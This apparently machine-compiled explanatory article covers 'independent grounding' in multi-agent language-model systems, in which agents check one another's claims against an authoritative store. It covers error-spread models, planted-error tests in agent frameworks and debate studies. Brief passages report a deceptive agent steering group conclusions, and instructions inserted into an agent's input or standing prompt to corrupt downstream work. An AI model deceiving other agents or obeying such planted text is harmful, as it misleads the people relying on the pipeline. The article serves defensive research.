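# Independent grounding in multi-agent AI systems: checking another agent's claims against a shared source

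## What independent grounding is and what it replaces

Independent grounding is a design for AI systems in which several programs, each built around a language model, work on one task and pass results to each other. Before a program relies on a fact reported by another, it looks the fact up itself in a source that the designers have chosen as authoritative. This check is meant to keep a single false statement from becoming a premise for everything that follows. The design replaces a common practice of treating whatever arrives in a message as true.

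A language model generates text using what training has fixed in its weights and the text it is currently given, called its *context*. An *agent* is a language model that has a role, instructions and usually tools, such as a database query or access to a payment system, and produces output that other agents or people use. The definition in *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) also requires planning, memory and a loop in which the model acts, observes the result and adjusts. Designers combine specialised agents because together they can take on problems beyond the capacity of any one of them (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*).

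In a *pipeline*, one agent's output becomes another agent's input. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a typical pipeline with four agents. A Researcher extracts exact figures from companies' filings with the US securities regulator, then an Analyst, a Writer and a Reviewer each work on the previous agent's output. The *handoff* is the point at which one agent's output enters another agent's context, and very little information may pass through it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) built a five-stage pipeline in which every agent started with a fresh context and, in the plain version, received only the previous agent's text. The instructions asked each agent for a "verified" summary, but none of them had anything to verify it against.

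An agent needs to check each *claim*, a single statement from a longer message that can be true or false by itself. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. A message often contains several claims. In an example from *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on an order and asserts three facts in support. B has only A's word for each fact, so it issues the refund even if A has reported a failed tool call as a success or an outsider has inserted instructions into A's input.

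In *retrieval*, software fetches records or passages that match a query and places them in the model's context. The *authoritative store* is the database, document set or register that the designers have chosen to settle certain facts. Agents read it but do not freely change it. "Authoritative" describes the role the designers gave the store and does not guarantee that its contents are true. For example, a firm might use its contract register to settle payment terms and its warehouse system to settle delivery dates. *RAG grounding failures*, part of a reference architecture from FINOS, an open-source foundation for finance, uses a similar term. It lists "authoritative knowledge source bases" among the capabilities of a multi-agent system, and includes databases, documents and graph-based collections under that heading.

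*Independent grounding* means that the receiving agent retrieves a fact from the authoritative store itself. It can use another agent's message to decide what to look up, but not as evidence of what the look-up will find. For example, it can take the contract number and the name of the relevant field from the message, but it must get the value from the store. A *handoff check* is a broader term for any comparison of a claim with the store at a handoff, whether the receiving agent or software between the agents makes it. Most published tests put the check in software or study memory that agents write themselves. Few test agents that each retrieve the fact again, so a good result for a handoff check does not necessarily apply to independent grounding.

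### An invented contract, with and without the second look

Suppose a company's contract register lists a payment term of 45 days from the invoice date for one customer. On 10 April, somebody asks the company's agents whether that customer is late paying an invoice dated 1 March. A research agent looks into the contract and reports a payment term of 30 days. The cause of the error hardly matters here. The agent may have read an old template, or the model may have filled in a common figure instead of copying the actual one.

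A payments agent must now decide whether the invoice is overdue. Without a second look-up, it adds 30 days to 1 March, gets 31 March, and concludes on 10 April that payment is 10 days late. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone who checks only the arithmetic will approve it. "Ten days late" is also a *derived claim*, a statement that an agent computes or infers from facts in the store but that the store does not record, so searching the register for it will turn up nothing that contradicts it. If a third agent then drafts a reminder or adds a late fee, it works from a statement that no longer mentions the 30 days.

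With independent grounding, the payments agent uses the same message only to learn that the contract has a payment term relevant to the question. It looks up the term in the register and gets 45 days, so the due date is 15 April and 5 days remain. Because this differs from the 30 days in the message, the agent can also report the mismatch before another agent uses the 30-day figure.

The two runs differ by one query, which corrects the research agent's error but could not correct an error in the register. If a clerk had typed 45 into the register where the signed contract has 60, the payments agent would have repeated the clerk's mistake with more confidence than without the query.

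### Four other ways to treat the message

Trusting the message takes the least work. The payments agent accepts the 30 days as given, and nobody compares the figure with the register again. On each fact, the pipeline is then only as reliable as its least reliable agent, because every later agent builds on what it received.

Designers can instead pass along a claim's *provenance*, a record of where it came from, what evidence supports it and who has passed it on. In the version that Cao and Dou tested, agents received this record but no new evidence, so the number in a mistaken claim such as "30 days, source: contract register" would still be wrong when it arrived, even with the source attached.

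In debate and voting, several agents answer the same question, and the system keeps the answer that holds up in the argument or gets the most votes. If all the agents have read the research agent's message, three votes for 30 days may all repeat the same mistake.

A single reviewer at the end reads the finished output. By then, the 30-day figure has led to the conclusion "10 days late" and perhaps to a letter. The reviewer can still catch the error by checking the register, but must first work out which earlier fact the conclusion depended on.

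Some experimental evidence supports the worry about votes and reviewers. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that agents drawing on one shared feed of information accepted rumours more than half of the time, both under majority voting and under review by a judge who had access to the original material. The errors lay in unverified connections between pieces of evidence rather than in a misreported database field, and the experiment did not have each agent query an authoritative store. Still, it shows that access to the originals is not enough by itself. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same danger in general terms, explaining that a local error can grow into a false consensus as more agents repeat an unsupported claim.

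*PCM* proposes a stricter variant of provenance. A component outside the agent's control records each tool call in a log that the agent cannot write to, and the agent's message includes the log records that support each claim. The receiver checks the signatures and records without contacting the original source, then marks each claim proven, unproven or failed. In the contract case, this should expose a research agent that reported 30 when its query returned 45. It would help less if the agent had queried the old template, because the log would accurately record a reply of 30.

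### The store and the agents' own memory

People use phrases like "shared knowledge store" for two different things, and the rule above works for only one of them. Agno's *Grounding research*, documentation for an agent-building framework, uses "shared knowledge base" for a body of documents that all the agents can search. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) uses "knowledge base" for an interlinked wiki that a language model continuously compiles from sources. The model settles contradictions once and answers questions from the wiki instead of returning to the raw documents each time.

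*Shared agent memory* is a store where agents write their own conclusions and later read them. It can look like an authoritative store to a receiving agent, since both answer queries and may sit in the same kind of database, but the two differ in who can write to them. Suppose the research agent had saved "payment term: 30 days" to the team's memory. A payments agent that looked up the term there would find 30 days and seem to have confirmation, but it would only be reading the research agent's message a second time.

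Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo express this mechanism in two equations. If Ω<sub>t</sub> is the shared memory at time *t* and *m<sub>i</sub>* is a message from agent *i*, the memory becomes Ω<sub>t+1</sub> = Ω<sub>t</sub> ∪ {*m<sub>i</sub>*}, and any later agent *j* produces its own message from the enlarged memory, *m<sub>j</sub>* = *A<sub>j</sub>*(Ω<sub>t+1</sub>). Neither equation depends on whether *m<sub>i</sub>* is true. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, also warns that each downstream agent treats shared memory as ground truth, and advises designers to catch fabrications before they enter it. In separate guidance, AWS recommends tools that fetch quickly changing facts, such as prices and stock levels, from authoritative sources, because cached copies are not sufficient.

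A wiki compiled by a model may cite good sources and contain fewer errors than the documents behind it. But it is still written by an agent, so an agent that needs independent grounding for a fact in the wiki has to check the cited source.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer programs shared a common store long before language models. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) describes a 1970s program that recognised connected speech from a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Its modules communicated through a global database called the *blackboard*, where any module could write a hypothesis, such as that a stretch of sound was the word "any", or modify an existing one. The blackboard is thus an ancestor of shared agent memory, not of the authoritative store. Its designers expected wrong entries, so every hypothesis carried a credibility rating.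 After another module predicted which words might extend a phrase, a module called VERIFY rated each candidate against hypotheses about the segments of sound, which were several levels nearer to the recording. This was closer to an independent check, although the segments were themselves another module's interpretation.

The argument for checking against the original comes from network engineering. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark considered how to move a file from computer A to computer B without damage. Bits can change on the disk, in memory, in the copying software or on the network, and making every step reliable takes a lot of work. They proposed a check between the two endpoints, in which B reads its finished copy back from disk, computes a checksum (a short number that almost always changes if the contents do) and sends it to A to compare with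 the original's checksum.

They also describe a case at M.I.T. in which intermediate checks gave false assurance. The network verified each packet on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But data was unprotected inside each gateway, and one faulty machine swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. This damaged the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. An agent that rewrites a sentence between two well-formed handoffs can introduce errors in much the same way.

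The parallel is imperfect because a checksum compares bits, while an agent may have to judge whether "a month" agrees with "45 days". Saltzer and colleagues also allowed for checks along the way where these improve performance. They called their argument "not an absolute rule" and warned that the end points must be identified with care, in a passage reproduced in lecture notes from UT Austin (2025). In the contract case, the end point could be the payments agent or the employee who approves the late fee.

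The look-up comes from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a text-generating model to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They called the model's weights its parametric memory and the index its non-parametric memory. For each question, a retriever selected the best-matching passages, and the generator wrote its answer from the question and the passages together. People can inspect and revise the index, or replace it when the world changes, without retraining the model. On questions where no retrieved passage contained the answer, the model still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. That helps in a quiz, but it also means that a model given retrieved text can produce an answer that the text does not contain.

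Agents have since begun to retrieve information repeatedly. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes agents that plan their searches and use what one database returns to query the next. Independent grounding adds the rule that each agent does its own retrieval just before it relies on a fact, even if an upstream agent has already looked it up.

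### Names for the pattern

The pattern does not seem to have one settled name. The closest is probably "tool-assisted grounding", which Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo use for agents that verify claims by calling external services, such as factual search or a product database. They distinguish it from debate, voting and supervisor agents, and note that supervisor agents are language models with similar failure modes. The term is broader than independent grounding because it also covers an agent that checks its own statement before sending it. Tan, Kurfess and colleagues use "post-hoc knowledge grounding" in *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support* for a framework that verifies agents' outputs after they are produced. *The Hallucination Snowball* uses the term "RAG gate" for a check that tolerates a 2% difference between figures so that rounding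 does not trigger it.

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) tested an arrangement close to independent grounding, though it goes by none of these names. Worker agents read documents and reported to a lead agent, on tasks where two documents contradicted each other. When workers' sources could overlap and the lead could inspect sources itself, the system consistently did better than a single agent, and better than a strict division of the documents among workers. However, the lead didn't have to check the sources before relying on a report, and the overlap between workers may account for part of the gain.

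## How an accepted claim becomes a shared error

A pipeline of fairly reliable agents can be much less reliable than any one of them. Suppose five agents work in sequence, each adds an error with probability 0.05, and nobody corrects earlier errors. All five avoid errors with probability 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.77, so nearly one run in four contains an error. With ten agents, the probability of an error-free run falls to about 0.60.

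Now suppose a check after each agent catches and repairs three quarters of new errors. The probability that an agent introduces an error and the check misses it is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so a run with five agents ends without errors with probability 0.9875<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.94.

Both results assume that errors occur independently. Agents that run on the same language model may well fail on the same inputs. If all five always failed together, 95% of runs would have no errors, but the remaining 5% would contain five errors each. A check that runs on the same model might also catch far fewer than three quarters of the errors that the model tends to make.

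The arithmetic also leaves out what the next agent does with an error. In the contract example, the payments agent wrongly concluded that the customer was late, even though it made no mistake of its own, because it relied on the research agent's figure of 30 days. Describing this requires a model of how a false claim passes from one agent to another.

### A model of spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu et al., 2026) models the spread of a single false claim much as epidemiologists model infections. An agent has *adopted* the claim if its output states the claim or its conclusion depends on it. For example, a payments agent that relies on the false claim "30 days" when it writes "ten days late" has adopted that claim, even though it doesn't mention it.

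The model has three ingredients:

- β, the adoption probability, is the chance that one message carrying the claim leads its reader to adopt it.
- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. It lumps together forgetting, self-correction and verification against outside sources.
- *A*, the message graph, records who reads whom. Its entry *a<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 otherwise.

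If *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, the next round follows from

*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − β *a<sub>ij</sub>* *s<sub>j</sub>*(*t*))].

The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers new adoptions. The product is the chance that no incoming message persuades the agent, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does. The equation counts two colleagues who repeat the same mistake as two separate attempts at persuasion, even if both got it from the same place.

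While few agents hold the claim, the equation simplifies to **s**(*t*+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*), where *I* is the identity matrix. The claim then grows when (1 − δ) + βρ(*A*) > 1, or equivalently when βρ(*A*) > δ. Here ρ(*A*) is the graph's *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*. It measures how strongly repeated rounds of messages amplify a claim.

When five agents all read each other, each receives four messages per round and ρ(*A*) is 4, so the claim spreads whenever 4β exceeds δ. Since δ cannot exceed 1, any adoption probability β above 0.25 is enough, however good the agents are at correcting themselves. Xie and colleagues fitted the model to five such agents and got β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so 4β is 1.48, about sixty times δ. If one agent starts with the claim, the expected number holding it is 2.5 after one round and 3.9 after two.

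The fits come from 20 trials per arrangement, each with five agents and five rounds. The table also includes each graph's spectral radius, which is calculated from the graph's shape.

| Arrangement | ρ(*A*) | β | βρ(*A*) | δ | Agents reached after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read each other | 4 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One hub exchanges messages with four others | 2 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0 | 100% |
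| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.005 | 92% |

These trials tracked a random codeword and counted an agent as "infected" once its output contained that exact string. A language model can copy a meaningless string without accepting anything as true, so the fitted β measures how readily text spreads between agents. The β for a false statement about a contract could be higher or lower.

The table also suggests that β may not be a fixed trait of the agents. The fitted β drops from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 when every agent reads every other, although Xie and colleagues treat an agent's susceptibility and the shape of the graph as two separate things that a designer could control. Perhaps an agent with four messages in front of it is less likely to copy from any particular one. Whatever the reason, a designer who measures β in one arrangement can't assume it will be the same in another.

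### The one-way chain

The last row of the table seems to contradict the criterion. In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it, and no message comes back. All the eigenvalues of such a graph are zero, so βρ(*A*) is zero and cannot exceed δ. Under the criterion, the claim should die out, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

The spectral radius is zero for a chain because it measures whether a claim returns to agents that have already passed it on and spreads further each time. In a chain, the claim passes through each agent and leaves at the far end, which in a pipeline is where somebody acts on the result. The spectral radius is also zero for any other pipeline without feedback, even one in which every agent reads all the earlier outputs.

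A simpler calculation is more useful for a chain that runs once, unlike the experiment, which ran for five rounds and gave each handoff several chances. If no agent recovers, the claim reaches the fifth agent with probability β<sup>4</sup>, because it has to survive four handoffs. This probability is about 0.72 when β = 0.92 but only 0.06 when β = 0.5, so an error is unlikely to reach the end of a long chain if the agents are sceptical enough.

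Xie and colleagues do not discuss the zero. They warn that the ratio βρ(*A*)/δ becomes unreliable when δ is close to zero and recommend the inequality βρ(*A*) > δ for those cases, but the inequality also gives the wrong answer for a chain. Their full equation closely matches the observed course of the chain. They describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis and say that it is not a calibrated predictor of risk. For the pipelines that this subject mostly concerns, it is better to use the full equation or the product of the handoffs than the criterion.

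### Where a second look enters the model

Independent grounding would mainly lower β. A payments agent that reads the payment term in the register does not adopt "30 days" from a message, however confident the message sounds. It would also raise δ, because an agent that looks a fact up again before each use can drop a false value it accepted earlier. It does not change *A*, since the agents still read each other's messages.

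The following example is only an illustration, because none of the experiments behind the fitted values had each agent retrieve facts again. If look-ups prevented three quarters of adoptions in the single-pass chain with β = 0.92, β would fall to 0.23, and the chance that the claim reaches the fifth agent would drop from 0.72 to about 0.003. The drop is this large because the reduction compounds at each handoff, as the small error rates did in the opening calculation.

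The group in which every agent reads every other agent is harder to protect. With δ at 0.025, β would have to fall from 0.37 to below 0.00625, a cut of more than 98%, before the claim stopped spreading. If repeated look-ups also raised δ to 0.5, β would only have to fall below 0.125. So in a group that talks for several rounds, it seems important for agents to look the fact up each time they rely on it, not only when they first hear it.

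A look-up can change β only for claims that can be checked against the store. An agent that receives a derived claim such as "ten days late" is as likely to adopt it as it would be without the look-up, unless it fetches the payment term and redoes the calculation. The model also assumes that the error starts with an agent. A wrong record in the register would reach every agent directly, so there would be no spread between agents to prevent.

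### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested how far an error spreads in software for building multi-agent systems. Each team had three or four agents, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source migration in the first agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. None of these experiments tested independent grounding.

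In five of the six frameworks, the notice reached every agent in every run. The exception was LangChain, where the agents worked in a one-way chain and the notice reached 89.2% of them on average, with wide variation between runs. In the other one-way chain, built in MetaGPT, it reached every agent, so the absence of loops gave little protection. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance role, but the notice spread through those teams too.

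How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent made it first. In the CrewAI and LangGraph frameworks, a manager or supervisor hands out tasks to workers and collects the results. When the error started with this central agent, it spread through the whole system in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The manager can catch a worker's error before other agents see it, but its own errors reach them as instructions or premises.

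The spreading model correctly predicts the direction of this result but doesn't explain its size. It uses the same β for every handoff, and with little or no recovery it predicts that a worker's error would eventually spread through the team too. The gap suggests that workers accept claims from a manager far more readily than the manager accepts claims from them. Scheduling may also contribute, at least in LangGraph, where a worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it and passes nothing on while idle.

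The tests also looked at the timing of corrections. When a correction was attempted at the second step, the team had already produced an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work, compared with 2.9 rounds by the fourth step and 3.9 by the sixth. This backlog is bound to grow with time. Its size gives some idea of how much work would need redoing, but it does not show that late corrections fail.

Planting the notice in an agent's instructions probably made it spread more easily, because models are trained to follow instructions. In a separate set of runs, the researchers stated a false claim plainly in an ordinary message. The rate at which it affected the final product was close to zero in most combinations of framework and task, although it reached 46.7% in one. A deliberate attacker, however, could corrupt the final product with a single message in most settings. β evidently depends on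 the claim and its apparent source as well as on the agents. This is a problem for a pipeline, where an honest mistake looks just like a normal result from the agent responsible for supplying it.

### Chains in which errors faded

Handoffs can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* measured this in 500 runs, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general subjects such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote a new version of the answer. The agents did not consult a store of facts. The researchers used reference facts and a language model's judgment only to score the answers afterwards.

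The resulting hallucination score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more of an answer's claims lack support. From the first agent to the last, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272 in three-agent chains and from 0.413 to 0.345 in two-agent chains. Factual accuracy also fell in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent scored 0.792 for accuracy, so adding two agents reduced unsupported claims but also slightly reduced accuracy.

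The paper's record of individual claims helps explain how both can happen. Of the tracked claims, 35.2% were errors that the next agent corrected, 21.3% were errors it left unchanged, and 7.3% were errors it made worse. The next agent weakened another 19.4%, dropped 11.4%, and distorted or removed 3.8% that had been correct. Deleting a claim lowers the score even if somebody needed the information. Weakening a claim may not help either. If the research agent's "30 days" became "around 30 days", the claim would look less risky, but the payments agent would still calculate the wrong due date.

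The score may also have fallen partly because a more careful model went last, rather than because the answer was passed along. The published averages match exactly if GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. A test with six different orders supports this explanation. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when LLaMA went last, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did. For one order that started with LLaMA, the paper attributes the result to later rewriting that increased hallucination.

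The comparison with retrieval is closest to grounding. A single model given retrieved documents had the highest accuracy of all the methods (0.815), but its hallucination score (0.352) was higher than that of the three-agent chain. The model answered once, with no handoffs, so the result is weak evidence about agents that check each other. It does suggest that the documents helped the model keep correct details that the chain of rewriters tended to lose.

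*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, by the same lead author, found the opposite trend in a different arrangement. Six agents answered 1,317 quiz questions and exchanged their answers over five rounds. Without any defence, hallucination grew by a factor of 1.34 overall, and by 1.45 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. A defence that included checking claims against outside sources reduced the overall factor to 1.08. It also adjusted how much agents trusted each other and isolated unreliable ones, so the reduction cannot be attributed to checking alone. The two studies use different questions and measures, but the spreading model would at least predict this contrast, since agents that keep rereading each other's answers can reinforce an error that a single pass might reduce.

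### Majorities that outvote without persuading

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-informed agents would persuade a mistaken one that it was wrong, as designers sometimes hope. Three agents debated a question for up to five turns. None tried to deceive the others, but some had read a false passage about the question, much as the research agent might have read an outdated template. No agent had an authoritative store to consult. The researchers tested three openly available models on questions of common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgment.

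The false passages lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points. Debates with one misinformed agent lost much less accuracy. The researchers compared each debate with a vote among three separate answers from the same model, one from a copy that had read the false passage. The debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 points when the debaters decided by vote. Two sound answers outvote a bad one even without discussion, and discussion gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the others.

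Becker and colleagues summarize this as majorities winning "by outvoting, not by convincing". In larger debates with five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents who started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. This hardly matters if the group's vote is the only output, but it matters a great deal if each agent then does its own part of a task, because most of the misinformed agents still rely on the false claim.

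The misinformed agents spread their error by disagreeing more often and by sometimes speaking last. Once another agent disagreed with them, it was no more likely to adopt their answer than any other dissenter's. The other agents adopted the false answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last in each turn, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. In a pipeline, the agent just upstream always speaks last before the handoff.

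Discussion did help in groups where most or all of the agents had read the false passage. Debate beat a vote without discussion by up to 24 points when the agents voted after debating, and by up to 29 points when the last speaker's answer decided. But when all three agents had read the passage, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen it.

Becker and colleagues tried two lightweight remedies. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when the agents decided by vote and all three were misinformed. It did no measurable harm when the information was true. A verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote changed some answers but never improved accuracy. The researchers attribute this to its timing, since the agents had already committed to their answers.

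A plain pipeline lacks even the protection of a majority vote. The payments agent gets the payment term from only one research agent, so no other answers can outvote "30 days".

### What tips the balance

The choice of architecture affects error rates. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, on tasks that included financial analysis, web research and software repair. Measured by failed tasks, teams had about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator that reviewed the workers' output, but these figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text the agents produced, rather than the number of mistakes.

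"Independent" can mislead here too, because it means that these agents worked separately and never read each other's output. A final step joined their answers without comparing them. Since no claim could pass from one worker to another, the 17.2 figure shows at most what happens when nobody compares the results, and is not evidence of a false claim spreading between agents. The coordinator's review was also a language model's judgment, rather than a check by each agent against an authoritative store.

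Failure rates varied by task more than the average suggests. In the financial analysis tasks, teams with a coordinator failed 37% of the time, compared with 65% for single agents. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, single agents failed 43% of the time and teams of independent agents 83%. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to splitting up work that one agent could do in a few steps. The coordinator's benefits also need to be weighed against the results of the hub tests described above. A central agent can stop a worker's error, but there may be no agent above it to stop its own.

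The first exchange seems to matter more than the length of the discussion. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gave each agent a different part of the evidence about a story, so the group could work out the truth only by pooling what its members had seen. With a deceptive agent in the group, 309 of 360 runs failed to produce a majority for the truth. About 85% of the eventual gap between groups with and without the deceiver had already appeared when the agents first shared their evidence, and later rounds widened it. More discussion made the groups more certain and mostly pushed them further in the direction they had already taken.

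The studies differ too much to give a single threshold, but they fit a fairly simple explanation. Errors tend to grow when agents can rely only on each other's messages, particularly if the error starts with a central agent or the messages circulate for several rounds. They tend to fade when a later agent has another way of knowing the answer, or when enough agents that never saw the error vote. In the experiments where errors faded, that other way of knowing was usually the model's own training. For example, a model trained on many texts about photosynthesis can often spot a mistake in another agent's account of it. Even among the general subjects in *Hallucination Cascade*, the average score ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes.

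A customer's payment term is a much harder case. It appears in one contract and one register, and probably nowhere in any model's training data. Thirty days is an ordinary term, so a careful agent would have no reason to doubt it. A longer chain or a longer debate cannot be expected to correct an error in a fact like this, because no participant has the right answer until one of them opens the register.

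## Looking a fact up again, step by step

Opening the register sounds like a single action. In practice an agent has to decide what to look up, find the right record and judge whether the record agrees with the message. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the message into claims.
2. Select the claims that the next piece of work relies on.
3. Turn each selected claim into a question for the authoritative store.
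4. Retrieve the record or passage that answers the question.
5. Compare the claim with what came back.
6. Label the claim supported, contradicted or not found.
7. Act on the label: use the stored value, return the claim to its sender, or pass it on marked as unverified.

Most of the measurements below come from tests of a single step, usually the comparison, with the right document supplied in advance. In these tests, neither a receiving agent nor software between agents carries out all seven steps.

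### From a message to a question

Suppose the customer in the contract example is called Norvale, and the research agent writes, "I checked Norvale's contract. Their payment term is 30 days from the invoice date, and they are a reliable customer." The message contains three claims: that the agent checked the contract, that the term is 30 days from the invoice date, and that Norvale is reliable. The payments agent selects the second because the due date depends on it, and it can ignore the third.

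Claim splitting in this form goes back to *FActScore* (2023), a method for grading long texts written by language models. It breaks a text *y* into a set *A<sub>y</sub>* of "atomic facts", each a short statement with one piece of information, and computes the share that a chosen knowledge source *C* supports:

*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A<sub>y</sub>*|) ∑<sub>*a*∈*A<sub>y</sub>*</sub> **1**[*a* is supported by *C*],

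where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score is relative to *C*, so the same text can score differently against a different source. Designers make a similar choice when they declare a store authoritative.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that the method assumes support is never debatable, every fact matters equally and the source does not contradict itself. Equal weighting suits a handoff poorly, because a message with nine correct background facts and one wrong payment term would score 0.9 and still lead to an unjustified late fee. The procedure therefore includes a selection step.

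Selection also removes statements that nobody could check. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a system that treats everything as verifiable may penalise a text for its examples and hypotheticals. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) put selection before splitting and let the model stop with "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized". Stopping is useful in a pipeline because a claim that cannot stand alone makes a poor query.

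The most obvious problem with splitting is that a claim can lose its context. If "their payment term is 30 days" becomes "the payment term is 30 days", the claim no longer refers to the customer, and a search could return anybody's contract. *TriQua* (2026) has a model read each claim alone and look for "pointers", words that make sense only with the surrounding text. The claim fails if the original text would have explained the pointer, but passes if the original was equally vague, since splitting didn't cause the problem. A payments agent should also send back claims that were vague in the original.

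Restoring context works against the purpose of splitting, a conflict that *The Warrant Gap* (2026) discusses. The paper also has a category called "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim locally but that some other condition defeats. Suppose Norvale's contract allowed 45 days in general but only 30 for small orders. The main clause would support the claim "the payment term is 45 days", but the agent would still calculate the wrong due date for a small order.

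*VetScore* (2026) manually checked how 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions were split into claims, and found problems in 11 (9%). Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a reference unresolved and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the splits changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120 passages, so the paper describes the problems as mostly minor. But a payments agent acts on a single claim, so a change in that claim's meaning can matter even when the average effect on scores is small.

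Next, the payments agent writes the question. It can use the record format in Solatorio's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) as a template. Each record has an identifier, an indicator, an entity, a time, a value, a unit and some metadata. The agent can fill in the entity (Norvale), the indicator (payment term) and the time (the contract in force on 1 March), and leave the value and unit to be filled in from the store. The question is then "What was Norvale's payment term on 1 March?" rather than "Is it 30 days?", which could steer the checker towards the reported answer.

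### Finding the right record

The register returns record C-204, which gives Norvale's payment term as 45 days from the invoice date. Before using the 45-day term, the payments agent should confirm that the record belongs to Norvale and was in force on 1 March.

Suppose instead that the query returns an expired contract with a 30-day term. The checking agent would label the claim supported, and the store would appear to confirm the error. A contract with a similarly named company could cause the same mistake. This is arguably worse than not looking the claim up, because it gives the next agent a reason to stop checking. It is also likely if the research agent found the wrong contract through the same search.

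Published accuracy figures for claim checkers rarely cover this problem. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a commercial fact-checking system that can search the web and public records, but they turned retrieval off because the benchmark supplied a document with every claim. Their result shows how well the system reads the right document, but not how often it would find that document.

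Long documents are also harder to check because some checkers can read only a piece at a time. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared the same checker's verdicts on whole documents and on pieces of about 500 words. When the wording that matched a claim was spread over several pieces, splitting the document changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change stayed below 5% on every dataset. A checker could make this error on a contract in which one clause sets the payment term and another, ten pages earlier, defines "invoice date".

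### What a handoff can carry

A better message can make several of these steps easier. The table compares four ways the research agent could hand over the payment term.

| Handoff | Example | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare value | "30 days" | Whether the value is plausible; for anything more, it must first work out which record to open |
| Value with a citation | "30 days, source: C-204" | Whether C-204 exists, concerns Norvale and contains 30 days, provided it opens the record |
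| Record identifier without the value | "Payment term: see C-204" | Whether C-204 is the right record; the value can come only from the store |
| Typed object | Named fields for the customer, value, unit, start date and record | Whether any field is missing or has the wrong type or unit; the value still needs the store |

For a simple fact, sending an identifier without the value is useful because the payments agent must look the term up before it can continue. But the agent then has no reported value to compare with the stored one, so it has no sign of the mistake if the identifier points to the wrong contract. If the value were sent too, a mismatch between a reported 30 and a stored 45 would prompt a closer look, but the agent could also skip the look-up more easily.

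In Solatorio's design, the model must attach a record identifier to each number, and the software that displays the answer compares the number with the record, so the comparison does not rely on the agent's diligence. A number without an identifier appears as unverified by default. If the model omits an identifier, the reader loses a useful confirmation but is not given a false one. The check covers only the number, so the rest of the sentence could still attribute a correctly matched number to the wrong customer.

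Typed objects prevent a different kind of error, in which a model miscopies a value while passing it on. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a Python environment that persists between its actions. The agent can keep a table or a database connection there as a working object, and a supervisor can place an object directly in another agent's environment without converting it to text. If the register returned 45, the other agent therefore receives 45, because no model has to retype it.

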